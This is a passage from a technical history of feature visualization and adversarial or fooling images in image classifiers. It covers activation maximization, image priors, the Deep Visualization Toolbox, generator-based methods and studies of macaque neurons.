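Szegedy and colleagues also found that a change too small for people to notice can make a network mislabel a photograph. They called the altered images adversarial examples and produced one for every image they tried. They made AlexNet label varied photographs "ostrich". The average change, over 64 examples, was less than 1% of the range of pixel values. The method also worked on the network from the 2012 cat paper, after they added a classifier for cars.

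Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune dispensed with the photograph. They had hoped to produce recognizable images, but most of what they got were fooling images: images that people cannot recognize and that a network labels with high confidence, meaning a high softmax probability. They tested a copy of AlexNet and a small network for handwritten digits, and used three methods:

1. Evolution of pixels. The computer starts from random pixels, changes some of them at random, and keeps the new image if it raises the network's confidence in any class above the best so far. The results look like television static.
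2. Evolution of patterns. Here the changes apply to a small formula-like network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, using functions such as sine waves. This favours symmetry and repetition. People using the same technique on a website had bred recognizable pictures simply by selecting the ones they liked.
3. Gradient ascent. This is activation maximization applied to the probability of a class, without a prior.

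They ran gradient ascent until the network's confidence reached 99.99%, and the images were still mostly unrecognizable. The table gives the median confidence for the evolved images and for real photographs.

| Images | Network | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved pixels | Digits | 99.99% |
| Evolved patterns | Digits | 99.99% |
| Evolved pixels | ImageNet | 21.59% |
| Evolved patterns | ImageNet | 88.11% |
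| Real validation photographs | ImageNet | 60.3% |

The ImageNet network was thus much harder to fool with static, although evolution still produced static that it classified with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The network's median confidence for photographs it labelled correctly was 86.7%, about the same as for the evolved patterns.

Many of the patterns make some sense once one knows the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has orange on blue, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explained that evolution needs to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the others. When they erased some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often dropped a little. They inferred that the network relies more on small and medium-sized features than on an object's overall structure.

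They also suggested that the confidence could be so high because a classifier divides all possible images among its classes, and the region it assigns to a class can extend far beyond the photographs of that class. The classifier has no option for "none of these", and the softmax measures only how far one score is ahead of the others. If 999 classes have equal scores and the remaining class scores about 16 higher, that class gets a probability of 99.99%, whether or not the image looks like a photograph.

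Training on fooling images helped only partly. The researchers added 9,000 of them to the ImageNet training set as an extra class, and the median confidence of newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the website to the extra class, so it had partly learned to detect the style of evolved images. For digits, the median was still 99.15% after 14 rounds of retraining. *SPOOF* (2025) shows that the problem persists. Its simple search, which changes a few pixels at a time, finds almost empty images that networks label with high confidence.

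### The dilemma of the prior

An image computed to study a unit therefore often needs a prior to be readable, but some of what people then see in it comes from the prior.

Nguyen and colleagues saw this trade-off in their own gradient ascent. A penalty on the squared norm made the images more recognizable but lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. More blurring made some images even clearer, but many classes never reached 99%. Yosinski and others developed a set of four such regularizers the following year. With these methods, the researcher chooses how much of the network's response to give up to make an image recognizable.

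Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, observe that once a prior contains information about what looks appealing, its effect is hard to separate from the network's. The two can sometimes be separated when the prior is simple. Some of Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions had large green areas, and they argued that the green must come from the network because their prior, total variation, treats red, green and blue alike. The smoothness of those areas could not be credited to the network in the same way, because total variation rewards smoothness.

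That kind of argument works only with a prior simple enough to reason about. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) replaces the formula with a second network, which learns a prior over natural images as it is trained to reconstruct photographs from a layer's activations. Nobody can work out from a formula what this learned prior will add.

### Two readings of an unreadable image

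When activation maximization produces an unreadable image, people disagree about whether the visualization failed or the image accurately shows what the network responds to.

Mahendran and Vedaldi lean towards the first reading. A classifier is trained and used on natural images, so its behaviour on other images is largely unspecified and, in their view, comparatively uninteresting. They add that the fine noise in adversarial examples is very unlikely to occur in a real photograph. On this view, the search needs a prior to keep it near natural images. But photographs can also contain fine patterns that people overlook and the network may detect, which weakens the argument.

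Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this is what happens, because ordinary datasets are full of "non-robust features". These are patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot perceive and a tiny change can reverse. To test this, they altered photographs imperceptibly so that a network would assign each one to a different class, labelled them with that class, and trained new networks on them. For example, a photograph of a dog might be altered so that the network classified it as a cat, then labelled "cat". A person would learn nothing about cats from that photograph, but networks trained only on such images did well on ordinary photographs, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify the class.

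Engstrom and colleagues offer evidence that bears directly on activation maximization. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had gone through adversarial training. In this kind of training, the computer first makes the small change to each photograph that increases the network's error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed version. As a formula, it looks for the weights θ that minimize

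E[max L(θ, **x** + **δ**, y)], with the maximum over all changes **δ** of norm at most ε,

where L is the error on an image **x** with label y, and E is the average over the training set. They then maximized units in the layer below the class scores, without a prior. For the ordinary network, the images mostly looked meaningless or much like the starting image. For the adversarially trained one, they showed recognizable features, which stayed the same from one starting image to another and also appeared in the unit's top-activating photographs.

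The search was the same in both cases, so it alone cannot explain the unreadable images. Something about the ordinary network makes them unreadable, which favours the second reading. The dilemma remains for ordinary networks, however, because the clear pictures describe the retrained network and not the one that gave unreadable images. Engstrom and colleagues themselves describe adversarial training as a prior, imposed on the network instead of on the picture, because it teaches the network to ignore small changes that people ignore too.

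An unreadable image need not contain a pattern that helps to identify a class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Examples that use predictive features should tend to work on other networks trained for the same task, but adversarial bugs should not.

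Nguyen and colleagues had shown their evolved patterns to a second ImageNet network that differed from the original only in its random starting weights. It gave 64.4% of them the same label as the original did, far more than the roughly 0.1% expected by chance. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figure was only about 19%. Many fooling images therefore contain features that more than one network has learned to associate with the class. But the extreme confidence seldom carried over. Even the two networks of the same design both gave the same label with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images, so that confidence depended mostly on the weights of the network for which the image had evolved.

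## The Deep Visualization Toolbox of Cornell and Wyoming, 2015

In June 2015, six months after publishing the fooling images, Yosinski, Clune and Nguyen joined Thomas Fuchs of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Hod Lipson of Cornell in releasing two tools for studying units. The first is a program that displays a network's activations live while the user holds things up to a webcam. The second is a set of four simple image priors for activation maximization. The fooling images had suggested that a search guided by a classifier mostly ends in unrecognizable patterns, but Yosinski and colleagues argued that the earlier priors might have been too weak.

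### A live view of every channel

The Deep Visualization Toolbox program comes with a close copy of AlexNet. It runs each webcam frame through the network and draws every channel of a chosen layer as a small greyscale picture, with bright spots where the channel responds. The fifth layer's 256 channels fill a 16 by 16 grid.

When the user selects a channel, the program enlarges that channel's picture and uses the deconvnet to project the channel's activity back to the pixels of the current frame. It also displays three blocks of nine pictures: synthetic images for the channel, the photographs that activate it most, and deconvnet pictures of those photographs.

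These three blocks come from stored files because they take too long to compute live. Searching the 1.3 million training photographs for the top nine for every unit took 40 hours, according to the software's guide, *Deep Visualization Toolbox* (Yosinski, 2015). The software computes the activations and the projection onto the current frame live, so a user who thinks a channel detects faces can test the idea immediately by turning away, covering an eye or holding up a cat.

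### Faces and flowers

Channel 151 in the fifth layer is the group's main example. The nine photographs that activated it most strongly all show human faces, but it also responded to a cat in front of the webcam and to photographs of lions. It kept responding when a face changed in size, pose, lighting or surroundings. None of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is for faces, although many of the photographs contain them. Yosinski and colleagues reasoned that the network had learned to detect faces because they help identify other classes. They also found channels for text and shoulders, which have no classes either.

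Le's group measured how accurately its 2012 face unit separated faces from other images. The toolbox group tried a wider range of faces on channel 151 but did not measure its accuracy, so nobody knows how many faces the channel misses or how often something else activates it.

A live test can correct the impression given by the stored pictures. While filming a cat on a flowered blanket, the group noticed that channel 2, supposedly a dog-face detector, also responds to flowers. Flowers are partly visible in the channel's synthetic images, but the stored deconvnet pictures cannot show them because none of the top nine photographs contains any. A top-nine list can easily miss a second preference like this. If the channel responds a little less to flowers than to dog faces, and the collection has plenty of dogs, dog photographs will fill all nine places.

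The discovery also depended on the user happening to show the blanket, since a live test covers only what is in front of the camera. The synthetic images didn't depend on what the user showed, but people might not have recognized the flowers in them without seeing the channel respond to the blanket.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, mention other units with two functions, such as detectors for both wheels and faces, and ask whether these help the network or are just imperfect results of training. They trained four networks of the same design from different random weights and looked for matching channels. In a comparison of two of the networks, 17% of the first-layer channels in one had no counterpart in the other with a correlation above 0.5, and in the fifth layer 75% had none. A picture of a fifth-layer channel may therefore describe only the network it came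 from, even if another network has the same design and training photographs.

The webcam also exposed a weakness in the classifier. When the camera showed a person and no object from the 1,000 classes, Yosinski and colleagues expected steady, low probabilities. They were low but varied a lot, often because of camera noise alone. The hidden fully connected layers were similarly unstable, while much of the computation in the lower layers was steadier.

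### Four operators

For the synthetic images, the Oxford group had subtracted a penalty from the class score. The toolbox group instead modified the image directly after each gradient step:

**x** ← r(**x** + η · ∂a/∂**x**),

where *a* is the unit's activation, η is the step size, and r is an operator that makes the image slightly more regular. This form allows operators that do not correspond to any penalty. As in the Oxford work, a value of zero means the average colour at that position, not black.

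| Operator | What it does | What it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | Multiplies every value by 1 − θ | A few extreme pixel values that dominate the image |
| Blur | Replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings | High-frequency patterns |
| Clipping by norm | Sets the faintest pixels to zero | Faint patterns that fill the background |
| Clipping by contribution | Sets to zero the pixels that affect the activation least | Patterns that hardly matter to the unit, even if they are bright |

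Decay has the same effect as the Oxford penalty. With θ = 0.1, a value of 100 loses 10 at each step and a value of 5 loses 0.5, so an extreme value lasts only if the gradient keeps restoring it.

Suppose a blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. In the middle of a long row that alternates between 1 and −1, every value becomes zero. A single edge, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, becomes 1, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −1. The blur removes the fine pattern but also softens the edge. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe this in *Feature Visualization* as a general drawback of penalizing high frequencies, because real edges contain them too. The toolbox group blurred only every few steps to save time, since several small blurs have about the same effect as a larger one.

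After decay and blur, almost every pixel still has some colour. The gradient is rarely exactly zero, so even pixels far from the main object drift towards patterns that raise the activation slightly. Clipping by norm removes this background by calculating the norm of each pixel's three colour values and setting to zero every pixel whose norm falls below a chosen percentile.

A faint pixel may still matter to the unit, however, and a bright one may not. The exact way to find out is to set one pixel to zero and measure how much the activation changes, but an image of 227 by 227 pixels would need more than 51,000 passes through the network. The group therefore estimated each pixel's contribution from a single gradient:

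contribution = |Σ x(c) · ∂a/∂x(c)|, with the sum running over the three colours *c*.

For example, a pixel with values 2, −1 and 0 and gradients 0.5, 0.5 and 3 has a contribution of |1 − 0.5 + 0| = 0.5. Because of the absolute value, the operator also keeps pixels that strongly lower the activation, but the gradient step already corrects those.

### Four settings out of 300

Each operator helped on its own, but too much decay made the search fail, and too much clipping made the pictures harder to interpret. To find good combinations, Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random ones, looked at the pictures, and picked four whose styles complemented each other:

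| Setting | Decay per step | Blur | Clipping by norm | Clipping by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | width 0.5, every 4 steps | lowest 50% | none |
| 2 | 30% | none | lowest 20% | none |
| 3 | 0.01% | width 1, every 4 steps | none | none |
| 4 | none | width 0.5, every 4 steps | none | lowest 90% |

The group wrote that the operators work even better in combination, but each of these settings uses only two of the four. The third, which the researchers considered the best single setting, uses no clipping. Its decay is so weak that a thousand steps would shrink a pixel value by only about 10%, so most of the effect probably came from the blur. This setting produced most of the class pictures and all of the paper's overview of the eight layers.

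The group chose these settings because they produced recognizable pictures, so the pictures' recognizability is weak evidence about the network. Pictures of the "gorilla" unit vary greatly with the setting. Setting 3 gives smooth, dense pictures, setting 2 gives fine patterns, and setting 1 leaves only a few important regions. An empty background under setting 1 doesn't show that the unit ignores backgrounds, because the operator blanks out half the pixels regardless of what the unit responds to.

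But the choice of setting cannot explain why different units give different pictures under the same setting. A blur contains no information about gorillas or beetles, so if one class unit gives something like a gorilla and another something like a beetle, the difference must come from the network.

Yosinski and colleagues also pointed out that some of the beetles have structure spanning more than 100 pixels. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels more alike, but it cannot arrange the parts of an insect. The group inferred that a classifier learns more about an object than the few features that distinguish it from other classes. For a jaguar, it would learn the spots and, to some extent, the four legs. This modifies the explanation that three of the researchers had given for the fooling images, though both results can hold, since a unit may respond strongly to a whole beetle and also to a pattern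 with only a few of a beetle's features. The group expected a prior learned from data to bring out still more structure, and tried one in 2016.

The researchers selected individual pictures as well as settings. For most of the classes in the paper, they printed four pictures they had chosen as interpretable, and they also hand-picked the examples for the eight layers. They wrote that people can nearly always guess the class from such a set, but they described no test with people who did not already know the answer. They also reported no activations for the finished images, so readers cannot tell how much each setting reduces a unit's response in exchange for a clearer image.

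Readers can partly correct for this selection, because the group also published a picture for every channel in the five convolutional layers, all made with setting 3, and put nine pictures for every unit online. These complete sets give a fairer idea of how often the method produces something recognizable.

### Why the search favours high-frequency patterns

The group also proposed a reason why a search without a prior produces so much fine texture. Their explanation starts with the first layer, where some edge filters respond to broad, gradual changes and others to fine stripes. Yosinski and colleagues measured these filters' average activations on ImageNet's validation photographs in four separately trained networks. The average was 90 for the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies and 5.4 for the five with the highest, probably because natural images generally contain more energy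 at low frequencies.

Suppose a second-layer unit combines a broad filter and a fine one. If its weight for the broad filter is 1, that filter typically contributes 90. The fine filter, whose typical output is 5.4, needs a weight of about 17 to contribute as much. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so the gradient reaching the fine filter is about 17 times as strong. A search that follows the gradient would then add fine stripes much faster than broad shapes, even though photographs contain less fine detail.

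The researchers called this a tentative hypothesis. They had measured the activations but not the second-layer weights, which the argument depends on. The argument also depends on why the activations are low. If a fine filter responds weakly because its own pixel weights are small, a larger second-layer weight may only compensate for that, and the gradient at the pixels need not favour fine stripes. Li and colleagues later published the activation measurements in more detail but did not compare the weights either.

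Another explanation involves the network's architecture. Olah and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand the patterns, but that strides and pooling seemed to be an important part of the cause. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed outputs is 1 at three pixels of every 2 by 2 block and −1 at the fourth, which forms a fine, regular pattern regardless of the image.

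Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the share of high frequencies in the gradient of a ResNet-50. It jumped at each max pooling step, and the curve changed clearly when they used average pooling instead. An untrained network showed a similar trend. Its random weights cannot have adapted to the statistics of photographs, so the toolbox group's hypothesis does not explain its high frequencies.

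The architecture cannot be the whole explanation either. Engstrom and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 gives recognizable pictures without any prior, while an ordinary one mostly does not. The learned weights must therefore matter too, whether or not they work the way the toolbox group proposed.

Blurring may hide part of what the unit responds to if the fine pattern it removes comes from the learned weights, but a pattern that comes mainly from strides and pooling has little to do with what the network has learned.

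### Several pictures for one unit

Even with a good prior, each search gives only one picture, which is a problem for units like channel 2 that respond to more than one kind of thing. Class units have the same problem, since the unit for "bell pepper" has to respond to red, yellow and green peppers, whole or cut open. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that when a search starts from random noise, different areas of the image develop towards different kinds of pepper and leave a jumble of fragments.

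Their multifaceted feature visualization, from 2016, therefore starts each search from the average of a cluster of similar photographs. To form the clusters, the computer records the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for each photograph of a class and reduces them to 50 numbers, then to two. These two numbers are the photograph's coordinates on a map where similar photographs lie close together. The computer then divides the map into ten clusters.

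For a hidden unit, the researchers used the 1,000 validation photographs that activate it most instead of photographs from a class. They also replaced the blur with total variation, the Oxford prior, because blurring had washed out sharp edges.

For "bell pepper", the results of the ten searches included a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The researchers set the number of clusters by hand, so ten pictures do not mean that the unit responds to ten distinct kinds of image.

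To see how closely a search follows its starting image, Nguyen and colleagues blended pairs of photographs from different clusters in varying proportions and started a search from each blend. The result usually resembled one kind of photograph or the other, rarely a mixture, and sometimes neither. Searches that started from a stuffed or cut pepper ended with something like a whole pepper, so the search does more than sharpen its starting image. The network may never have learned to connect stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be so common in training that the gradient leads to them from almost anywhere.

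The pictures have much more natural colours than earlier ones, and the researchers took the improved pictures as evidence that the network encodes an object's details and surroundings. The colours are weaker evidence of this, because the starting averages already contain realistic colours. In one example, the average of the "milk can" photographs had a blurry brown surface, which the search turned into a table with a milk can on it. The brown came from the photographs, though the network may have supplied the form of the table.

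Some of the pictures for "grocery store" looked like rows of fruit. The network's top labels for two of them were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. This makes sense because many training photographs of grocery stores show shelves of fruit. A picture computed for one class unit can therefore be better evidence of what another class looks like than of its own.

The researchers compared their pictures with those from earlier methods, using classes shown in the earlier papers. They found their own more recognizable but called this a subjective judgement. Olah and colleagues later wrote that the approach had "limited success".

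For hidden units in the first two layers, the starting image made no noticeable difference to the picture. From the third layer up, the pictures differed more and more, first in rotation and colour and later in the objects themselves. But in the hidden fully connected layers, Nguyen and colleagues found units that gave the same picture from very different starting images. One, for example, gave a yellow dog whether the starting image showed a white photocopier or a truck.

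Another of these units always produced an image of something like a turtle with goggles. The photographs that activated it included turtles, scuba divers and sharks, but also bells, human faces and trucks. The researchers first thought it might detect "something underwater" or combine several unrelated concepts. They tried the deconvnet on the photographs, but its pictures were too noisy to show what the unit detected. They then tried layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a unit's activation among the pixels of a photograph, and it highlighted round, goggle-like shapes in a turtle, a metal bell, human heads and car wheels.

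A preference for round shapes could explain both the odd assortment of photographs and the single synthetic image. The researchers still thought the unit might combine different concepts, but left the question open. They could have used the toolbox to test the simpler explanation by holding a plain circle up to the webcam.

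## Images drawn by a trained generator, 2016 and 2017

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the toolbox group's blurring and clipping with a prior learned from photographs. Their search changes a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, instead of the pixels. A trained generator then turns the code into an image. The pictures have natural colours and often show one whole object, such as a table lamp with its shade and base. They are easier to recognize than earlier ones but harder to interpret, because the generator may have supplied part of the object.

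### How the generator learns

The generator came from work at Freiburg. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, trained generators to reverse part of an AlexNet-type network. For the generator behind most of the new pictures, the network was CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The computer runs an ImageNet photograph through CaffeNet and keeps only the activations of the first fully connected layer. These activations are the code, and the generator has to rebuild the photograph from them. Training reduces the sum of three losses:

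1. The image loss is the squared difference between the pixels of the rebuilt image and those of the photograph.
2. The feature loss is the squared difference between the activations that the two images produce in CaffeNet's last pooling layer.
3. The adversarial loss is high when a second network, the discriminator, can tell the rebuilt image from a real photograph. The discriminator is learning to do so at the same time.

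The feature loss is included because two images can look alike even when their fine details are in slightly different positions. If a reconstructed lawn is shifted by one pixel, many pixel values are wrong, but nobody would notice. The adversarial loss makes the images sharper.

### Searching for a code

To picture a unit, the researchers fix the weights of both networks and look for the code

**h*** = arg max *a*(G(**h**)) − λ‖**h**‖,

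where G(**h**) is the image the generator makes from code **h**, *a* is the unit's activation for that image, and λ is 0.005. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit down to the pixels, as before, and then on through the generator to the code.

Suppose a very small generator turns a code of two numbers (p, q) into an image of three pixels (p, p, q), so the first two pixels always match. The unit has weights 3, −1 and 1. Starting from zero, a step of size 1 along the pixel gradient gives the image (3, −1, 1), with an activation of 11. The gradient with respect to the code is (2, 1), because the weights of the first two pixels add up to 2. A step of size 1 along this gradient gives the image (2, 2, 1), with an activation of 5. The generator cannot produce the contrast between the first two pixels, although the unit responds strongly to it.

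The search could still reach codes that were unlike any photograph's and that the generator had not been trained on. The group therefore ran the validation photographs through CaffeNet, measured the standard deviation of each number in the code, and kept that number between zero, the minimum for a ReLU, and three standard deviations during the search. This clipping improved the pictures substantially.

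Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of λ, step size and number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images, reasoning that the purpose of activation maximization is to produce interpretable pictures. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognizable it was, so the quality of a picture can't be used to judge how close the search came to the unit's highest activation.

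Generators that took a convolutional layer's activations as their input code produced repeated fragments, while those that used a fully connected layer's activations produced coherent objects. One explanation is that each number in a fully connected code can affect the whole image, while each number in a convolutional code affects only a small area. A search over convolutional codes would then have to adjust each area without anything to settle the overall content, such as whether the image shows one robin or four.

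### Other networks, other photographs

The pictures of CaffeNet's class units showed whole objects, which suggested, as the earlier beetles had, that a classifier learns more than a few distinguishing features. To check whether the generator was copying training photographs, the group took a sample of the pictures and searched for the photograph of the same class most similar to each one, comparing both pixels and the activations in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. It found no sign of copying.

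The same generator worked well for an AlexNet trained on a different image collection to recognize 205 kinds of places. It worked less well for a network that classifies human actions in video frames. This may be because that network's architecture differs from CaffeNet's, or because its training images show people doing things, whereas ImageNet photographs mostly show objects.

Architecture alone can make the pictures worse. GoogLeNet and the 50-layer ResNet were also trained on ImageNet, but their pictures were poorer than CaffeNet's. ResNet's were the poorest, even though it was the most accurate of the three networks. The generator was trained on CaffeNet's activations, so it may suit CaffeNet best. The greater depth of the other two networks may also weaken the gradient. In either case, a poor picture of a ResNet unit does not mean that ResNet has learned less about the class.

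For CaffeNet's hidden units, the pictures mostly agreed with those from multifaceted feature visualization and had more realistic colours and textures, but the generator rendered human and animal faces badly. The group also pictured hidden units in the network for places. Other researchers had already covered parts of photographs to find the regions that excite these units, and asked people to name what the regions had in common. The synthetic images generally fitted those names. For one unit that people had labelled a television-screen detector, the images also showed people on the screen.

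### From explaining a unit to generating images

Different starting codes often led to almost the same picture. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the pictures were all close-ups of a single plant against green, much like the nine photographs that most excite the unit, while ordinary cardoon photographs vary far more. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this by treating the search as a way of sampling images. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image **x** among images of class *c* is proportional to p(**x**) · P(c | **x**), where p(**x**) is its probability among images in general and P(c | **x**) is the classifier's probability for the class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the update

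**x** ← **x** + ε₁ · ∂log p(**x**)/∂**x** + ε₂ · ∂log P(c | **x**)/∂**x** + noise.

The first added term, the prior, moves the image towards images in general. The second, the condition, moves it towards the chosen class. The noise keeps the search from settling on one image.

Earlier methods differ in which terms they include. With only the condition term, the search produces fooling images. Decaying the pixel values is equivalent to using a simple prior in which each pixel value follows a bell curve around the average. The 2016 generator method decays the code in the same way and uses no noise.

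The formula may also explain why Simonyan and colleagues got poor pictures when they maximized a class's probability. The gradient of a probability contains the probability as a factor, and taking the logarithm removes it. If the class starts at a probability of 0.001, the gradient is a thousandth of the log probability's gradient.

The researchers used an autoencoder to learn the prior on codes. If **h** is a code and R(**h**) is its reconstruction, the difference R(**h**) − **h** points roughly towards more typical codes. In the version that worked best, the generator turns the code into an image, CaffeNet's lower layers turn the image back into a code, and the search moves slightly towards this new code. The strength of this term, ε₁, had to be very small, 0.00001 compared with 1 for the condition. Without this term, a search for "planetarium" kept returning the same image. When the term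 was too strong, the search drifted from one generic image to another and no longer showed a planetarium.

The researchers applied the method to a fifth-layer channel that the toolbox group had identified as a face detector. They ran ten searches of 200 steps each and kept the images that made this channel by far the most active at its position. The images included human faces from various angles, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. The houses suggest that the channel responds to a pair of dark openings as well as to real faces. A few photographs of such houses could confirm this.

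However, most of the paper is about making images. It begins with the long-standing goal of generating photorealistic images, and the classifier is a replaceable part that determines what the image will show. When the researchers replaced it with a captioning network, they could generate an image from a sentence. They also filled in missing parts of photographs. To judge quality, they tested whether a separate Google classifier recognized the intended class. It did for 59.6% of the generated images and 76.1% of real photographs.

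A realistic picture isn't necessarily an accurate description of the unit, because the dome in a realistic planetarium could have come from either the classifier or the prior. Like the Montreal group's clamped sampling, the method also searches for images that are typical of a class rather than those that excite the unit most.

### What the generator adds

A lawn mower on grass poses the same problem as the bird on the branch. Nguyen and colleagues argued that if a synthetic image for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, people can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. This argument works for a search that starts from noise and uses no learned information about lawns. It is much weaker for a generator trained on photographs in which mowers usually stand on grass, because the generator may be unable to produce one without the other.

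To test whether the generator imposes realism, the group trained three new networks, each on 2,000 classes. Half were the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained altered copies of the same photographs. The researchers cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged them for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. They then used the original generator to picture the units for both kinds of class. Images for the ordinary classes often showed coherent, sharp objects in natural colours, while images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, false colours or washed-out detail.

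A similar test showed why the pictures for some units never showed a whole object. The picture for "school bus" often had a bus at the edge of the image. Only 2% of the training photographs in that class showed the whole bus in a standard view, compared with 31% for "table lamp" and 49% for "brambling", a kind of finch. The researchers moved the standard views from five such classes into new classes of their own and trained another network. The picture for the new "school bus" unit showed an entire bus with wheels and windows.

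These experiments show that the generator can produce unrealistic or incomplete objects when such images strongly activate a unit. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a later study of monkeys, explains that this generator is more flexible than most because codes unlike any in the training set can produce images that resemble no particular object.

But the controls do not show what the generator draws when part of an image does not affect the unit's activation. A network that has to tell an ordinary goldfish from a cut-up one must learn to detect the cuts, and one that has to separate standard views of a bus from other views must learn something about whole buses. An ordinary classifier does not have to learn either. If its "table lamp" unit responds only to the shade, images with and without a base would excite it equally, and the generator would probably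 add a base because most lamps in photographs have one. The whole lamp is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the shape of a lamp.

The group's experiment with poorly trained networks suggests the same thing. A copy of CaffeNet trained on a tenth of the photographs classified 20.2% of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 57.4% for a fully trained copy. Its pictures were worse but still recognizable. The researchers took this as a sign that the generator is not too closely tied to a well-trained network. The result could equally mean that the generator turns even crude information from a classifier into something recognizable.

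In the most convincing cases, a picture led researchers to a prediction they could check without the generator. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches and trees but no birds, although the generator could draw birds. The researchers then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The network had evidently learned to associate branches with birds.

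Another such case involved a network that classifies whole videos. The synthetic videos had no continuity between frames, which could have been a fault of the method. But when the group shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's classifications hardly changed, so it was making little use of frame order.

In their 2019 survey, the researchers were more cautious about the pictures. They acknowledged that a feature in a picture may come from the prior, the network or both, and called for rigorous ways of evaluating the methods. They also warned against using the pictures to compare networks, since a prior may suit one network better than another. They still cited the experiments with altered photographs as evidence that the generator can produce many kinds of image.

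### Recordings from monkeys

Neuroscientists adopted the Freiburg generator because it gave them a manageable way to search for images that excite living neurons. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of six macaques, a region in which many neurons respond to complex shapes such as faces. Nobody can compute a gradient through a living brain, so they used a genetic algorithm:

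1. The generator makes 40 images from 40 codes, starting with random grey textures.
2. The monkey sees each image for a tenth of a second while an electrode records how strongly the neuron fires.
3. The ten codes with the strongest responses survive unchanged, and the computer makes 30 new ones by combining and randomly altering codes, favouring those that produced stronger firing.
4. The cycle repeats, for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

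The researchers first tried the procedure on CaffeNet, using only its activations. Most of the evolved images excited their units more than any of over 1.4 million photographs did. For the "honeycomb" unit, the evolved image gave about 1.4 times the activation of the best photograph. (Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, later used artificial units for a more systematic evaluation that would have been impractical with living neurons.)

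In the monkeys, firing rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The researchers compared the strongest response to an evolved image with the strongest response to a set of reference photographs and drawings. The difference was significant in 25 of the 46 experiments, and in 24 of those the evolved image produced the stronger response. The reference sets were small, with 108 or 2,550 pictures for the neurons illustrated in the paper, so a photograph outside the set might have produced a stronger response than the evolved image.

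The images evolved for one of these neurons repeatedly showed a brown shape topped by a small pink or brown area with dark spots. Of the 2,550 pictures, the neuron responded best to monkeys' faces and torsos. The evolved images share some of these features but don't depict a monkey. At another site, photographs of a masked and gowned animal-care worker who visited the monkeys daily produced slightly stronger responses than the evolved images, which somewhat resembled that person.

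A high firing rate shows that an image contains something the neuron responds to, but the effective part could still be small. To test whether the evolved images also indicate how neurons respond to other images, Ponce and colleagues used AlexNet's activations to find photographs that were similar to an evolved image, moderately similar or very different. In three monkeys, the similar photographs produced stronger responses than the other photographs, but weaker responses than the evolved images. Similarity to an evolved image therefore predicted how neurons would respond to photographs that had played no part in the search.

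### The same neuron with two generators

Testing the same neuron with different generators can separate the neuron's contribution from the generator's. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, did this with two macaques. They used the Freiburg generator, whose images tend to look like textures or fragments of objects, and BigGAN, which produces realistic images of objects but is much worse at reconstructing arbitrary images. They ran a separate search with each generator and mixed the two sets of images in the same session, so that responses from the same neuron, or small group of neurons, guided both searches.

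At one site in the inferotemporal cortex, the Freiburg generator ended with a brown curved surface, while BigGAN ended with a bird-like creature on grass. The bird's neck had a similar curved edge, and the two sets of images produced about the same firing. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image might have concluded that the neurons detect birds.

Wang and Ponce also estimated which areas of each image mattered to the response. Across sites, the maps for the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when the same neurons guided both searches and 0.004 when different neurons did. The images were only slightly more alike for the same neurons than for different ones. The researchers concluded that the neurons respond to local patterns that can occur in very different scenes. The whole object pictured thus depends largely on the generator, while the neuron may contribute only an edge or patch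 of colour. However, the overlap between the maps is small. The generators also differ in both architecture and training, and the experiment cannot show which difference matters.

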